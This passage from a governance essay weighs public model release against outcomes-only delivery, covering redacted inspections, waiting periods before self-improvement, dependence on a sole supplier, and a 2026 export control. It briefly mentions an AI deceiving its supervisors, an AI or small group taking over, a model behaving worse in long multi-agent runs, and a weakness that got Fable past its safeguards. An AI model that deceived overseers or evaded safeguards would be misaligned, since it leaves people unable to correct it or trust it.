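Patel expects the delay to lengthen. To release a model, a company has to build filters and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model in skills such as designing slides, none of which helps it develop better AI. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage of Patel's essay that cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. The firm estimates that Anthropic accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year, and that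 training, experiments and this internal use take up more than 70% of the company's computing power. These are an outside investor's figures, but they fit Patel's view that customers are becoming less important to the company than its research.

### What outsiders can find out

People who can use a model can test it themselves. If the developer released only outcomes, such as cures, the public could tell from them that the model was powerful, but not whether it deceived its supervisors. For that, they would have to rely on the developer or on inspectors.

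When METR inspected Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Preventing this capability leakage also kept the public from checking how fast Anthropic's research was going.

An earlier case shows why the details matter. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two. The private version described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

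Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters even though it is trivial as a measurement. The company's stock-market filing said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the threshold had plausibly been crossed by then. Someone with only the public version of the report could not have known how close the judgment was.

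*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. If so, regulators may be able to examine these models. A regulator with access to a private model could tell the public more about its risks than people could learn from a cure it helped produce, though the regulator might face the same pressure to keep the details confidential.

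### Power inside the company

A company with the only copy of the strongest model can use it in research, business or politics before anyone else has anything comparable. The two concerns that participants raised most often in Field and colleagues' study were concentration of power and fast progress out of public view. A developer that shares only cures would still have this power, on top of any bargaining advantage over the people who depend on the cures.

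AI Futures Notes warns about a takeover on behalf of one person or a small group, as well as one by an AI with its own goals. Better control of the AI could make the first kind easier, since a model that does exactly what a few executives want would pass a test of obedience. Wider access would give other companies, governments and researchers similar abilities, which they could use to understand what was happening and respond.

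Public release would only partly reduce the company's advantage. A subscriber who can run a few copies of the model doesn't have the power of a company running hundreds of thousands, and the company can cut the subscriber off. But other people would at least know what the model can do, and could use it to prepare.

### Reasons not to release the model

The most serious reply is that some users would use the model for terrible things, such as building biological weapons or attacking computer systems. AI Futures Notes accepts that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term. It says the effect over one to five years is less clear, because earlier access would also help more people learn about the risks and build defences.

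The balance probably differs between biology and computing. Defenders can use a model to find and repair software flaws, as in Project Glasswing, so refusing all requests to find flaws would hurt them as well as attackers. Defence is likely to be harder in biology, but a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without depriving defenders of as much. Companies could also keep public models well behind private ones permanently, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. According to AI Futures Notes, this might work but would take great discipline and cost a lot of money. If a much stronger model then reached the public suddenly, people would be less prepared than if they had seen steady improvement.

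A second reply is that rivals could use the model for their own AI research. AI Futures Notes says this may be the biggest drawback of public release. Suppose a rival would need 18 months to match the leading developer's current model, and access to that model makes the rival's research 1.5 times as fast. The rival would need only 12 months, so access would shorten the lead by six months. The rival would also reach dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving everyone less time to make AI safe.

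Rivals could also distil the model, and the defences against this are weak. A company that keeps its model entirely private avoids the problem unless someone steals the model or its outputs.

AI Futures Notes guesses that the benefits of public release outweigh both kinds of help to rivals, but it gives no estimate of either. Whether a reader agrees will depend partly on who the rivals are. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He runs Anthropic and has a commercial interest in keeping ahead, but someone without that interest could share his fear and think six months of the lead worth protecting.

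### Releasing a model that refuses AI research

A company could release a model that refuses to help with frontier AI research. Patel suggests this might be sensible, and AI Futures Notes reports that Anthropic has begun trying it. Patients, teachers and engineers could use the model as usual, but it would not help a rival improve a training method.

It's hard to decide what the model should refuse. A faster way to multiply large tables of numbers would help weather forecasters as well as AI developers. Refusing all such work would make the model much less useful, but if it refuses only requests that mention AI, a rival can avoid mentioning it or break a project into innocent-looking pieces.

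Refusals also do little to prevent distillation, because a rival can train on ordinary answers about mathematics and code and then use its own model for AI research. The refusals would probably hinder some of the people public release was meant to help, including outside safety researchers, who could not study how the model behaves when it does AI research.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard attacked Anthropic's version as unfair and unsafe. In June, Howard (2026) proposed the reverse, under which the company with the top model could not use it to develop frontier AI but everyone else could have access to it. He thought this would stop the frontier from advancing, but the second-placed company could use the top model to build a better one. That company would then have to stop, and a third could overtake it in the same way. Howard opposes slowing AI down, and offered the idea to show what he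 thought a company that favoured slowing down should accept.

Releasing a restricted model still gives outsiders more evidence than releasing none. The restrictions help protect the developer's lead by limiting the most direct help to rivals, but rivals can still gain a lot by distilling the model.

### Making companies wait

Other proposals restrict the company instead of its customers. On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, a limit on AI improving itself, and control over the pace of development. The limit on self-improvement is a waiting period during which a significantly more capable model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" (quoted in full in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at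 first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version.

A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster. During a 90-day wait, researchers do 90 days' worth of work at the old speed, when they could have done 108 with the new model. Once they have the new model, they can make up the missing 18 in 15 days, so the total delay is about two weeks for each generation of models.

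Lifland's forecasting model gives results of a similar size. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, the delays would be two weeks and four weeks. The estimates are very uncertain, but Lifland thinks that even the longer wait is much too short.

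Patel supports Amodei's idea with one large change. No company could use a model to build its successor until the public had used that model for at least 90 days. Millions of users would then find faults that the company had missed, and governments could see what was coming. Patel wants the rule to apply to the whole industry. Companies could still finish their safety work before release.

AdamYedidia found the essay persuasive, but doubted that a trouble-free period of public use would be strong evidence that a model could safely build its successor. A model may behave well when it answers customers and badly when thousands of copies work together for weeks with access to training code. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) also says that problems with groups of agents, long tasks and memory can take longer to find. Under her proposed rule,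 a company could use a new model internally only for safety testing for at least the first 10 days, possibly rising to 90.

Each rule would affect a developer that wanted to supply only outcomes differently.

| Proposal | Requirement | What an outcomes-only developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve AI | Keep the model private and use it for AI research after the wait |
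| annawang | Allow only safety testing for at least 10 days | Keep the model private and use it for anything after the wait |
| Patel | Give the public at least 90 days of use before the model helps build another | Keep the model private and design cures with it, but never use it to build another model |
| Howard | Give everyone else access, and don't use the top model for frontier AI | Not comply without abandoning the policy |

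### Supplying outcomes without building a successor

Patel's rule shows that one can object to a large gap without objecting to outcomes-only delivery. A developer could follow the rule by using its private model to design medicines and repair software, but never to work on AI. A mistake by the model might then lead to a flawed drug, which clinical trials could catch, but it would be much less likely to shape the next model's goals.

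The restriction would leave some of the danger in place, because the developer could still use a model nobody else could match to manipulate a market or an election. The public would also need a way to know that employees were obeying the restriction. Inspectors would need access to records of what the model did, and would have to decide whether a task such as designing a faster chip counts as AI research. Anthropic's redactions suggest that inspectors could publish their verdict more easily than the evidence for it.

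If only one developer accepted these limits, its lead would shrink. If its rivals used AI freely and their research moved twice as fast, it would lose half a month of its lead every month. The developer in the earlier calculation would then use up its six spare months in a year, even if it released nothing. An industry-wide rule would reduce this loss, but it wouldn't bind companies in countries that hadn't adopted it. Lifland thinks that a slowdown long enough to make the risks very small would probably require agreement with China.

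Still, the original argument for protecting a lead was that it gives the developer time to make its AI safe. A developer loses that justification for withholding its model from everyone else if it spends the time using the model, which it can't fully control, to build stronger ones as fast as it can. The objection therefore defeats outcomes-only delivery when the developer can use its private model without restriction, but not when the developer keeps the model out of AI research until it can show outside inspectors that this use is safe, and gives them enough access to judge.

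## Dependence on the provider

Inspectors can check that a developer uses its private model safely, but their checks do not oblige the developer to keep supplying anyone. A country that receives finished medicines and repaired software may come to need them while its own laboratories fall behind. How objectionable this is depends on what the developer could do with its position as supplier.

### Reliance and domination

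Nearly everyone relies on strangers for food, and few people mind, because someone who quarrels with one baker can buy bread from another. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes a different relationship, domination, in which one party can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not it ever does. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but he could give one tomorrow, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit says this slave is not free, though he would count as fairly free if freedom meant being left alone.

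Suppose the leading developer gives a country free supplies of a cure that nobody else can make. It has not missed a shipment in ten years and has asked for nothing in return, but no law or contract obliges it to continue. The country's government now has to vote on an AI treaty that the developer opposes. The developer has made no threat, but the health minister will think about the next shipment and may advise the government to abstain. On Pettit's account, the developer dominates the country despite its generosity, because it could stop the shipments at will.

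A defender of the developer could reply that ending a gift is not interference, just as a gardener who stops giving her neighbour tomatoes has not restricted the neighbour's freedom. Pettit accepts that failing to help is not usually interference, but he thinks it can be, depending on what people could reasonably expect. His example is a pharmacist who refuses, without good reason, to sell an urgently needed medicine. The longer a country has relied on the cure, the more the developer resembles the pharmacist, especially if hospitals have closed the wards that offered the older treatment.

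### Exit, rivals, stockpiles and rights

Pettit describes two ways to reduce domination. The weaker party can gain enough power to resist, or someone else can hold the stronger party to rules. The option to leave, rival suppliers and stockpiles give the weaker party more power, whereas enforceable rights rely on an outside authority.

Exit means being able to do without the provider and suffer only bearable harm. Suppose a developer's drug saves nine patients in ten. If an older drug saves eight, the developer can threaten only the loss of one more patient in ten. If the older drug saves none, the developer can demand almost anything.

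Rival suppliers offer better protection, as long as they are independent of each other. Two companies under the same government protect a buyer no better than one if that government bans exports. Outcomes-only delivery also weakens this protection, because its purpose is to keep rivals from catching up.

A stockpile buys time. If a country holds *S* months of supply and needs *R* months to find or build a replacement, its patients go without for

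*R* − *S* months

or not at all if *S* is at least as large as *R*. With a year's supply in store and a replacement 30 months away, they would go without for 18 months. The country can shorten the gap by storing more pills or by preparing a factory in advance.

Recipients can store pills for years, but they can't store surgical operations or the responses of hosted software. Services therefore leave them with the least to fall back on if the provider withdraws. Services also transfer the least capability to rivals, so a developer that chose delivery forms only to protect its lead would tend to choose those that make its customers most dependent.

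An enforceable right constrains the developer even if the country has no stockpile. The developer can still physically stop a shipment, but it has to justify this to a court that can penalize it. The right is weaker if the only court is in the developer's country, and weaker still if that country's government can override the contract.

### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

Nuclear energy raised the same problem in the 1940s, because the materials and skills needed for nuclear power can also help to make a bomb. In March 1946, the US State Department published an early solution, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. It is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the government committee, and David Lilienthal, who led its expert advisers.

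The advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspectors could not police rival national programmes. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine, enrichment plant and plutonium-producing reactor, and would do all research on atomic explosives. Anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose, so inspectors would not have to guess at motives.

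Nations and companies would do the safer work. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine without restriction and run small research reactors under licence. Later they could run power stations on fuel leased from the authority. The fuel would be "denatured", or mixed with material that made it unsuitable for bombs. The advisers estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one such power station might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

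The advisers worried about dependence as well as weapons. They wrote that a complete international monopoly "would be hard to live under" and might eventually make the plan lose its support. They therefore wanted to centralize only what security required, although they estimated that the authority's own plants would still generate about half of all atomic power. They also thought it unwise to exclude outside experts from the dangerous work.

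Nations would not have to trust the authority's good will. It would spread its plants and stockpiles among them, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs. The United States would lose nearly all the advantages it then had. An outcomes-only developer, by contrast, asks others to give up a dangerous capability while keeping it for itself, which is much harder to defend.

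The plan also depended on a line between safe and dangerous materials that the advisers warned would "not stay fixed". In April the State Department (1946) had to release an expert statement correcting public misunderstanding of how much safety denaturing could provide. Denaturing has since worked better for uranium than for plutonium. Ordinary reactor fuel contains too little of the explosive form of uranium to make a bomb without further enrichment, but in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with plutonium it described as reactor-grade.

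Nobody found out whether countries would have accepted the arrangement in practice. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the United Nations with a revised version that added punishments no country could veto. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, rejected it and wanted the United States to give up its bombs first.

### Article IV and the fuel bank

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, left civilian nuclear work to individual states. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It also commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information, which is close to the opposite of delivering only finished outcomes.

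Article IV does not mention enrichment, the process that raises the share of the useful form of uranium. Iran and several other countries say that the right to peaceful nuclear energy includes enrichment, and American governments have generally denied this. The disagreement matters because a plant that enriches uranium to about 5% for power stations can also enrich it to the 90% or so used in weapons. Reaching 5% takes more than half of the work needed to reach 90%.

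The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, runs a fuel bank intended to reduce countries' need to enrich their own uranium without forbidding them to do so. The agency's board approved the bank in December 2010. The Times of Central Asia reports that donors gave $150 million, enough to cover an estimated 20 years of operation. The donors included the United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation.

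The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metals plant in eastern Kazakhstan. According to the IAEA, this is typically enough to fill the core of one large reactor or to refuel it three times, which could power a big city for three years. The Diplomat (2019) reported about 450 reactors in operation worldwide. So the bank could supply one country whose fuel was cut off, but it could do little if a major supplier stopped serving many countries at once.

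A country can draw on the bank only if it meets five conditions, which the IAEA lists on its website:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant.
- The country cannot get uranium on the market, from another state or by any other means.
- The agency's latest report found that the country had not diverted declared nuclear material.
- The agency's board is not considering any problem with inspections there.
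- The country has a comprehensive inspection agreement that covers the uranium supplied.

The country must pay the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel and may not enrich, reprocess or re-export it without permission. The agency's director general decides whether a request meets the conditions.

These rules move the decision away from the supplier. A seller that dislikes a country's foreign policy can refuse to deal with it, but the director general has to apply published criteria. Politics can still affect the decision, because the board can disqualify a country by opening a question about its inspections. Another plant also has to turn the bank's uranium into fuel before a reactor can use it, so a country could qualify for the uranium and still have trouble finding a manufacturer.

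The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports, citing the plant, that nobody had requested any of the reserve since it opened in December 2019. An emergency reserve may reassure people or discourage a cut-off without being used, so this does not make the bank a failure. But without any requests, no one has tested how quickly the bank would respond, or whether it would serve a country that its donors disliked.

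Kazakhstan itself does not plan to depend on the bank. In November 2026 its president said he wanted a national uranium reserve large enough to supply the country's planned power stations for more than 100 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan aims for 100-year uranium reserve* (2026). Kazakhstan is the world's largest uranium producer, so it can build such a reserve more easily than most countries.

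### Why some countries wanted their own enrichment

Some governments had already seen suppliers change the terms. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply India's Tarapur power station with fuel for 30 years. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and a 1978 American law then required customers like India to open all their nuclear sites to inspection. India refused, the United States stopped supplying fuel, and France took over in 1982. The United States had a serious reason to act, but a 30-year contract had still failed because the supplier's legislature passed a new law.

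In the 1970s, Iran bought a stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company based in France, and expected to receive a tenth of its output. After the 1979 revolution, the two sides disputed the investment, and Iran never received the enriched uranium. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

Fear of a cut-off can't explain everything Iran did afterwards. Iran built an enrichment plant that outsiders learned about only in 2002, and later enriched uranium close to weapons grade, far beyond what an ordinary power station needs. Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026) reported in May that Kazakhstan was willing to store this uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal. A fuel guarantee can reassure a country that worries about its electricity supply, but it doesn't help a government that wants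 the option of building a bomb.

Other countries worried that a guaranteed fuel supply would become a reason to take away their right to produce their own. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were among six that abstained when the board voted on the fuel bank. Brazil had built up its own enrichment after the United States cast doubt on its supply contracts in the 1970s. The IAEA says the bank does not affect any member's right to develop its own fuel facilities.

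The United Arab Emirates made the opposite choice. It gave up uranium enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, and has since opened four large reactors and signed fuel contracts with companies in several countries. If one supplier refuses to deliver, it can turn to another. This suggests that governments can accept permanent dependence on a market more readily than on a single provider. If only the leading developer can make a cure, governments have no other supplier to turn to.

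### Vaccine doses and vaccine know-how

During the COVID-19 pandemic, poorer countries received both finished vaccines and help in learning to make them, through separate programmes. COVAX, run by the World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine alliance Gavi and the research funder CEPI, supplied doses. It aimed to deliver two billion by the end of 2021, but it delivered its billionth in mid-January 2022. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose. COVAX had shipped nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories when it closed at the end of 2023.

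Rich countries had bought much of the early supply directly from manufacturers. COVAX had also counted heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. The Serum Institute had a contract and could make the doses, but when infections surged in India in March 2021, the government held back exports to supply Indians first. Deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November.

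India could make that choice because AstraZeneca had shared its method as well as its product. The knowledge helped protect people in India, where the factory was, but countries waiting for Indian doses now depended on the Indian government instead of a British company.

In June 2021 the WHO announced a programme to teach manufacturers in poorer countries to produce mRNA vaccines. Moderna and Pfizer, which sold such vaccines, did not share their production methods, so Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, worked from published information, including the genetic sequence of Moderna's vaccine. It had made its first laboratory batches by early 2022. The programme later trained manufacturers in 15 countries.

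By 2026 the programme had produced a working manufacturing process, trained staff and several candidate vaccines for COVID-19 and other diseases, but no licensed product. Falling demand for COVID-19 vaccines partly explains this, and the programme had a small fraction of COVAX's money. Still, five years is a long wait in a pandemic. COVAX's doses arrived late, but they protected people whom no training programme could have reached in time.

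The comparison favours sending finished goods in an emergency and teaching people to make them before the next one. It also indicates how large *R* can be. A country that starts learning only after its supplier has stopped may need a stockpile that lasts for years.

### Zuckerberg's "dole"

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, applied a similar worry to AI in *Personal Superintelligence*, an essay published in July 2025. He wrote that others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, and that humanity would then "live on a dole of its output". He said Meta would instead give everyone a personal AI to help them pursue their own aims.

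"Dole" is British slang for unemployment benefit, and the comparison is less damning than Zuckerberg intended. A person who qualifies has a legal right to the benefit. An official who dislikes her cannot stop the payment at will, and she can appeal if he tries. She relies on the state, but it doesn't dominate her in Pettit's sense, at least while the courts work. The people in the earlier example who receive a free cure have no such right to it, and they would be better off if they did.

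His essay also raises a concern that legal rights don't remove. People who receive everything as a finished outcome may have less chance to make things or to decide what is worth making, even if their supply is secure. The earlier examples of tutoring and half-formed scientific ideas support this concern.

Meta's alternative would leave much of the dependence in place. A personal AI that runs on Meta's computers is still hosted software, so it has the problems Stallman identified, and Meta could change or withdraw it. Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released for others to run themselves. He had a product to sell, and his objection applies most strongly to a provider that cannot be replaced, which Meta itself could be.

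### How a leading state could use dependence

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways a state that leads in AI could use benefit sharing to coerce other countries. It could restrict technology that would otherwise spread through ordinary trade, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for an agreement that preserves its lead. Or it could share AI on good terms, wait until another country's economy and public services relied on it, and then threaten to cut off access unless that country adopted a particular policy.

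They point out that leading states might see such leverage as an advantage of benefit sharing. Even rules sincerely meant to improve safety can create this leverage. Their example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose restrictions improved security but also left a lasting inequality between states with and without nuclear weapons.

Delivering only outcomes would remove some of the leverage that comes from controlling access to AI systems, because a recipient would not have built its tax office or hospitals around a foreign model. But a state could threaten to withhold medicines instead, and a government would probably find that harder to resist than a threat to cut off office software, because patients would be at risk.

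### The export controls on Claude Fable

In June 2026, foreign nationals briefly lost access to both versions of Anthropic's latest model. On 9 June, the company had released Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, to trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it to deny both to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. This was the first export control aimed at specific AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026).

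Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company also objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over what it called a narrow weakness.

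Amazon researchers had found the weakness, a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could do the same, including one from a Chinese developer. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the order did very little to keep dangerous abilities from foreigners.

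The government approved Mythos for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models and more information about misuse. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

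The immediate harm was limited because the outage was short and users had reasonable alternatives in Anthropic's older models and other companies' products. But even a short-lived order showed foreign governments that they could lose access. They got Fable back on terms that they had not negotiated and that Washington could change, so what Pettit calls domination continued after the interference ended in July.

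Shamir's *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) recounts how European politicians of very different views called for more independence, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called the order proof that an American "kill switch" was real. It cited earlier cases, such as Adobe's suspension of services in Venezuela in 2019 under US sanctions. The council warned that running American models in French data centres would not solve the problem, though it might help France to bargain. It wanted Europe to build its own advanced models.

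Brussels had announced measures to strengthen European chips and cloud computing before the order, so the Fable affair did not start this policy. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes the order as reinforcing an existing fear that the White House was unreliable. If that fear prompts Europe to fund a serious competitor, such controls will have weakened the US lead they are meant to protect.

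A developer that supplied only outcomes would be subject to the same government. The order on Fable disabled a hosted model overnight, whereas an order to stop exporting a medicine would leave existing stocks in place, so patients with a stockpile would have some time. But a promise by the developer never to withhold a cure would not bind its government. In June, Anthropic had to cut off customers it wanted to keep serving.

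### Guaranteeing a product with one maker

The fuel bank works because uranium is a commodity. When a country draws on the reserve, it pays for replacement uranium, which several companies can supply. If the leading developer is the only maker of a cure and stops selling it, nobody can replenish the stockpile.

A guarantee for such a product would have to include the ability to make it. The developer could place the recipe in escrow by giving it to an independent body that releases it only under agreed conditions. Software customers already use escrow to obtain source code if a supplier goes bankrupt. The body could release the recipe to approved manufacturers if shipments stopped for, say, 60 days without a safety reason that outside experts accepted. Until then, rivals would not have access to the recipe unless someone stole it.

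The mRNA programme suggests that a written recipe would not be enough, because manufacturers also need practice. Suppose a factory starting from the recipe alone would take 36 months to produce a safe drug, but one that had already made a small batch each year could reach full production in 12. Yearly practice would therefore cut the stockpile needed from three years' supply to one. The factory's workers would know how to make the drug, so the developer would lose that secret but keep most of its lead in AI.

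Escrow is much less attractive for a general AI, because releasing the model would permanently give rivals its abilities. A developer can therefore guarantee a medicine without losing much of its lead, but it can't guarantee access to its best model in the same way.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests letting foreign governments and citizens buy shares in the company instead, with voting rights and a share of the profits. Some of the company's data centres could be located in other countries, which might seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises. Spreading data centres this way resembles the 1946 plan to spread atomic plants among nations.

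Neither measure would directly secure a supply of medicine. Shareholders might vote for higher prices, and poor countries could afford few shares, as Bostrom acknowledges. A seized data centre would have limited use if the company had already erased the model. Still, a company with powerful foreign owners and valuable buildings abroad would have more to lose from an unfair cut-off, and so would its government.

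### When dependence is a fair price

The best argument for accepting dependence is that the alternative may be worse for the people who depend. Suppose a capability could cause a catastrophe, such as the release of an engineered virus, and each independent holder has a 0.1% chance of causing one in any year. The chance of at least one catastrophe over *t* years with *n* holders is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^(*n* × *t*)

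The chance over ten years is about 5% with five holders and 39% with 50. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out any help extra holders might give in defending against a virus. But if the danger is anywhere near this large, a poor country might sensibly prefer receiving medicines from one of five holders to becoming one of 50 itself. Dennis and colleagues point out that poorer countries could suffer most from such a disaster because they have fewer resources to respond.

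In Pettit's theory, someone with a weapon that nobody can defend against also has the power to interfere at will, so spreading such a capability could expose everyone to many new masters. A person who cares about domination might therefore accept that only one provider has a dangerous capability, if others controlled how it used its position.

The argument justifies withholding only what is dangerous. The 1946 advisers let anyone use radioactive tracers because tracers could not help to make a bomb. A general AI that could design a virus may be dangerous enough to withhold, but the recipe for a diabetes drug is not. A developer that also withholds the recipe is protecting its sales, and it cannot use public safety to justify the risk that patients will lose their supply. Outside experts would need to review regularly what counts as dangerous, since new defences could make some items safe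 and new discoveries could make others dangerous.

Withholding must also make people safer to justify the dependence it creates. If weaker models can already do what the developer is keeping back, as Anthropic said of the flaws that Fable found, recipients depend on the developer and nobody is safer. If competitors were about to reach the capability on their own, the same would be true within a few months.

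Recipients would then need protection that did not depend on the developer's good will. For a medicine, they would need a stockpile in their own territory, a recipe in escrow, a factory whose staff have practised using it, and published rules applied by someone other than the supplier. The developer's government would also have to be bound, probably by treaty. India's experience with Tarapur shows that a new law can override even a formal agreement, so stocks and factories that recipients physically hold protect them better than promises do.

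Finally, recipients should have a real say in the terms before they depend on the supply, while they can still refuse. No AI developer or government has yet offered an arrangement that meets these conditions. For medicines and other goods that can be stored, such an arrangement would be expensive but feasible. For services and access to a general AI, the provider could still stop the supply at any time, so recipients would need either a second provider or a much better reason to trust the first than its past generosity.

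## Benefits that recipients cannot understand or check

A hospital may have a full stockpile of a cure, and a legal right to more, but not know how the cure works. How much this matters depends on what the hospital needs to find out: whether the cure works, why it works, or what other effects it has on patients. If the developer withholds its explanations, some of these questions become much harder to answer than others.

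### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not work out how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, and researchers still disagree about what it does in the brain. Doctors could use both drugs sensibly because they could see whether patients improved. Trials make that judgment more reliable, and researchers can run them without knowing how the drug works. They assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, so that only chance and the drug can make the groups differ, and then compare the results.

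A drug can also come with a good explanation and still kill people. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that steady the heartbeat, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, on patients whose heartbeats the drugs had already steadied. Of the 755 patients who took one of them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. So a health ministry that wants to know whether the leading developer's cure works should prefer a good trial to an explanation, and the developer can allow the trial by handing over only pills.

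### Harms that a trial misses

Trials are much worse at showing what else a drug does. Let *p* be the share of patients whom a side effect harms. The chance that a trial of *n* patients includes no case is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a side effect affects a proportion *p* of patients, the chance that a trial of *n* patients will include no cases falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If none of 3,000 patients suffers the side effect, researchers can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 1,000. A side effect at that rate would harm about 1,000 of the drug's first million users.

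In 2021, about one in 50,000 younger British adults who received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine developed a dangerous clotting disorder. A trial that vaccinated 20,000 such people would have had a 67% chance of producing no cases. The disorder was so unusual that doctors noticed it once millions of doses had been given. They would have had more trouble noticing that a drug slightly raised the number of ordinary heart attacks.

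Other harms take years to appear. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone, diethylstilbestrol, to prevent miscarriages. A trial in 1953 found that it did not prevent them, but many doctors kept prescribing it. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston investigated a rare vaginal cancer in eight young women, and found that seven of their mothers had taken the drug. Researchers who followed the pregnancies only until birth could not have found the cancer risk. Even if an AI ran a thousand trials at once, it would have to wait for the children to grow up to detect a harm like this.

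Some changes affect everyone, so there is no unaffected group to use for comparison. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators in the 1930s because, unlike several alternatives, the gases were neither poisonous nor flammable. If researchers had given the new refrigerators to half the households in a city, they would have found the new models safer than the old ones. But they would have missed the harm from the gases rising into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone, because that ozone protects both groups of households from ultraviolet light.

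In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out from the chemistry that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer, eleven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. They could do this because everyone knew what the gases were. Knowing why something works can therefore be the only way to learn in time what else it does, which is a better reason to share explanations than curiosity. A chemist can at least analyze a pill and start looking for side effects, but she has nothing to analyze if the developer's AI advises a government on how to run its economy. The government could try the advice in a few districts first, but workers and goods would move between those districts and the rest, which would distort the results, and some changes would be hard to undo.

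### Trusting an expert whom nobody can question

People constantly depend on things they don't understand, and the philosopher John Hardwig defended this in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that someone can have good reason to believe a claim without the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think an expert has that evidence. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors. No author had the time or skill to do all the work, so even the experts had to trust each other. Hardwig concluded that a person who insisted on checking everything herself would often be less rational than one who deferred to experts.

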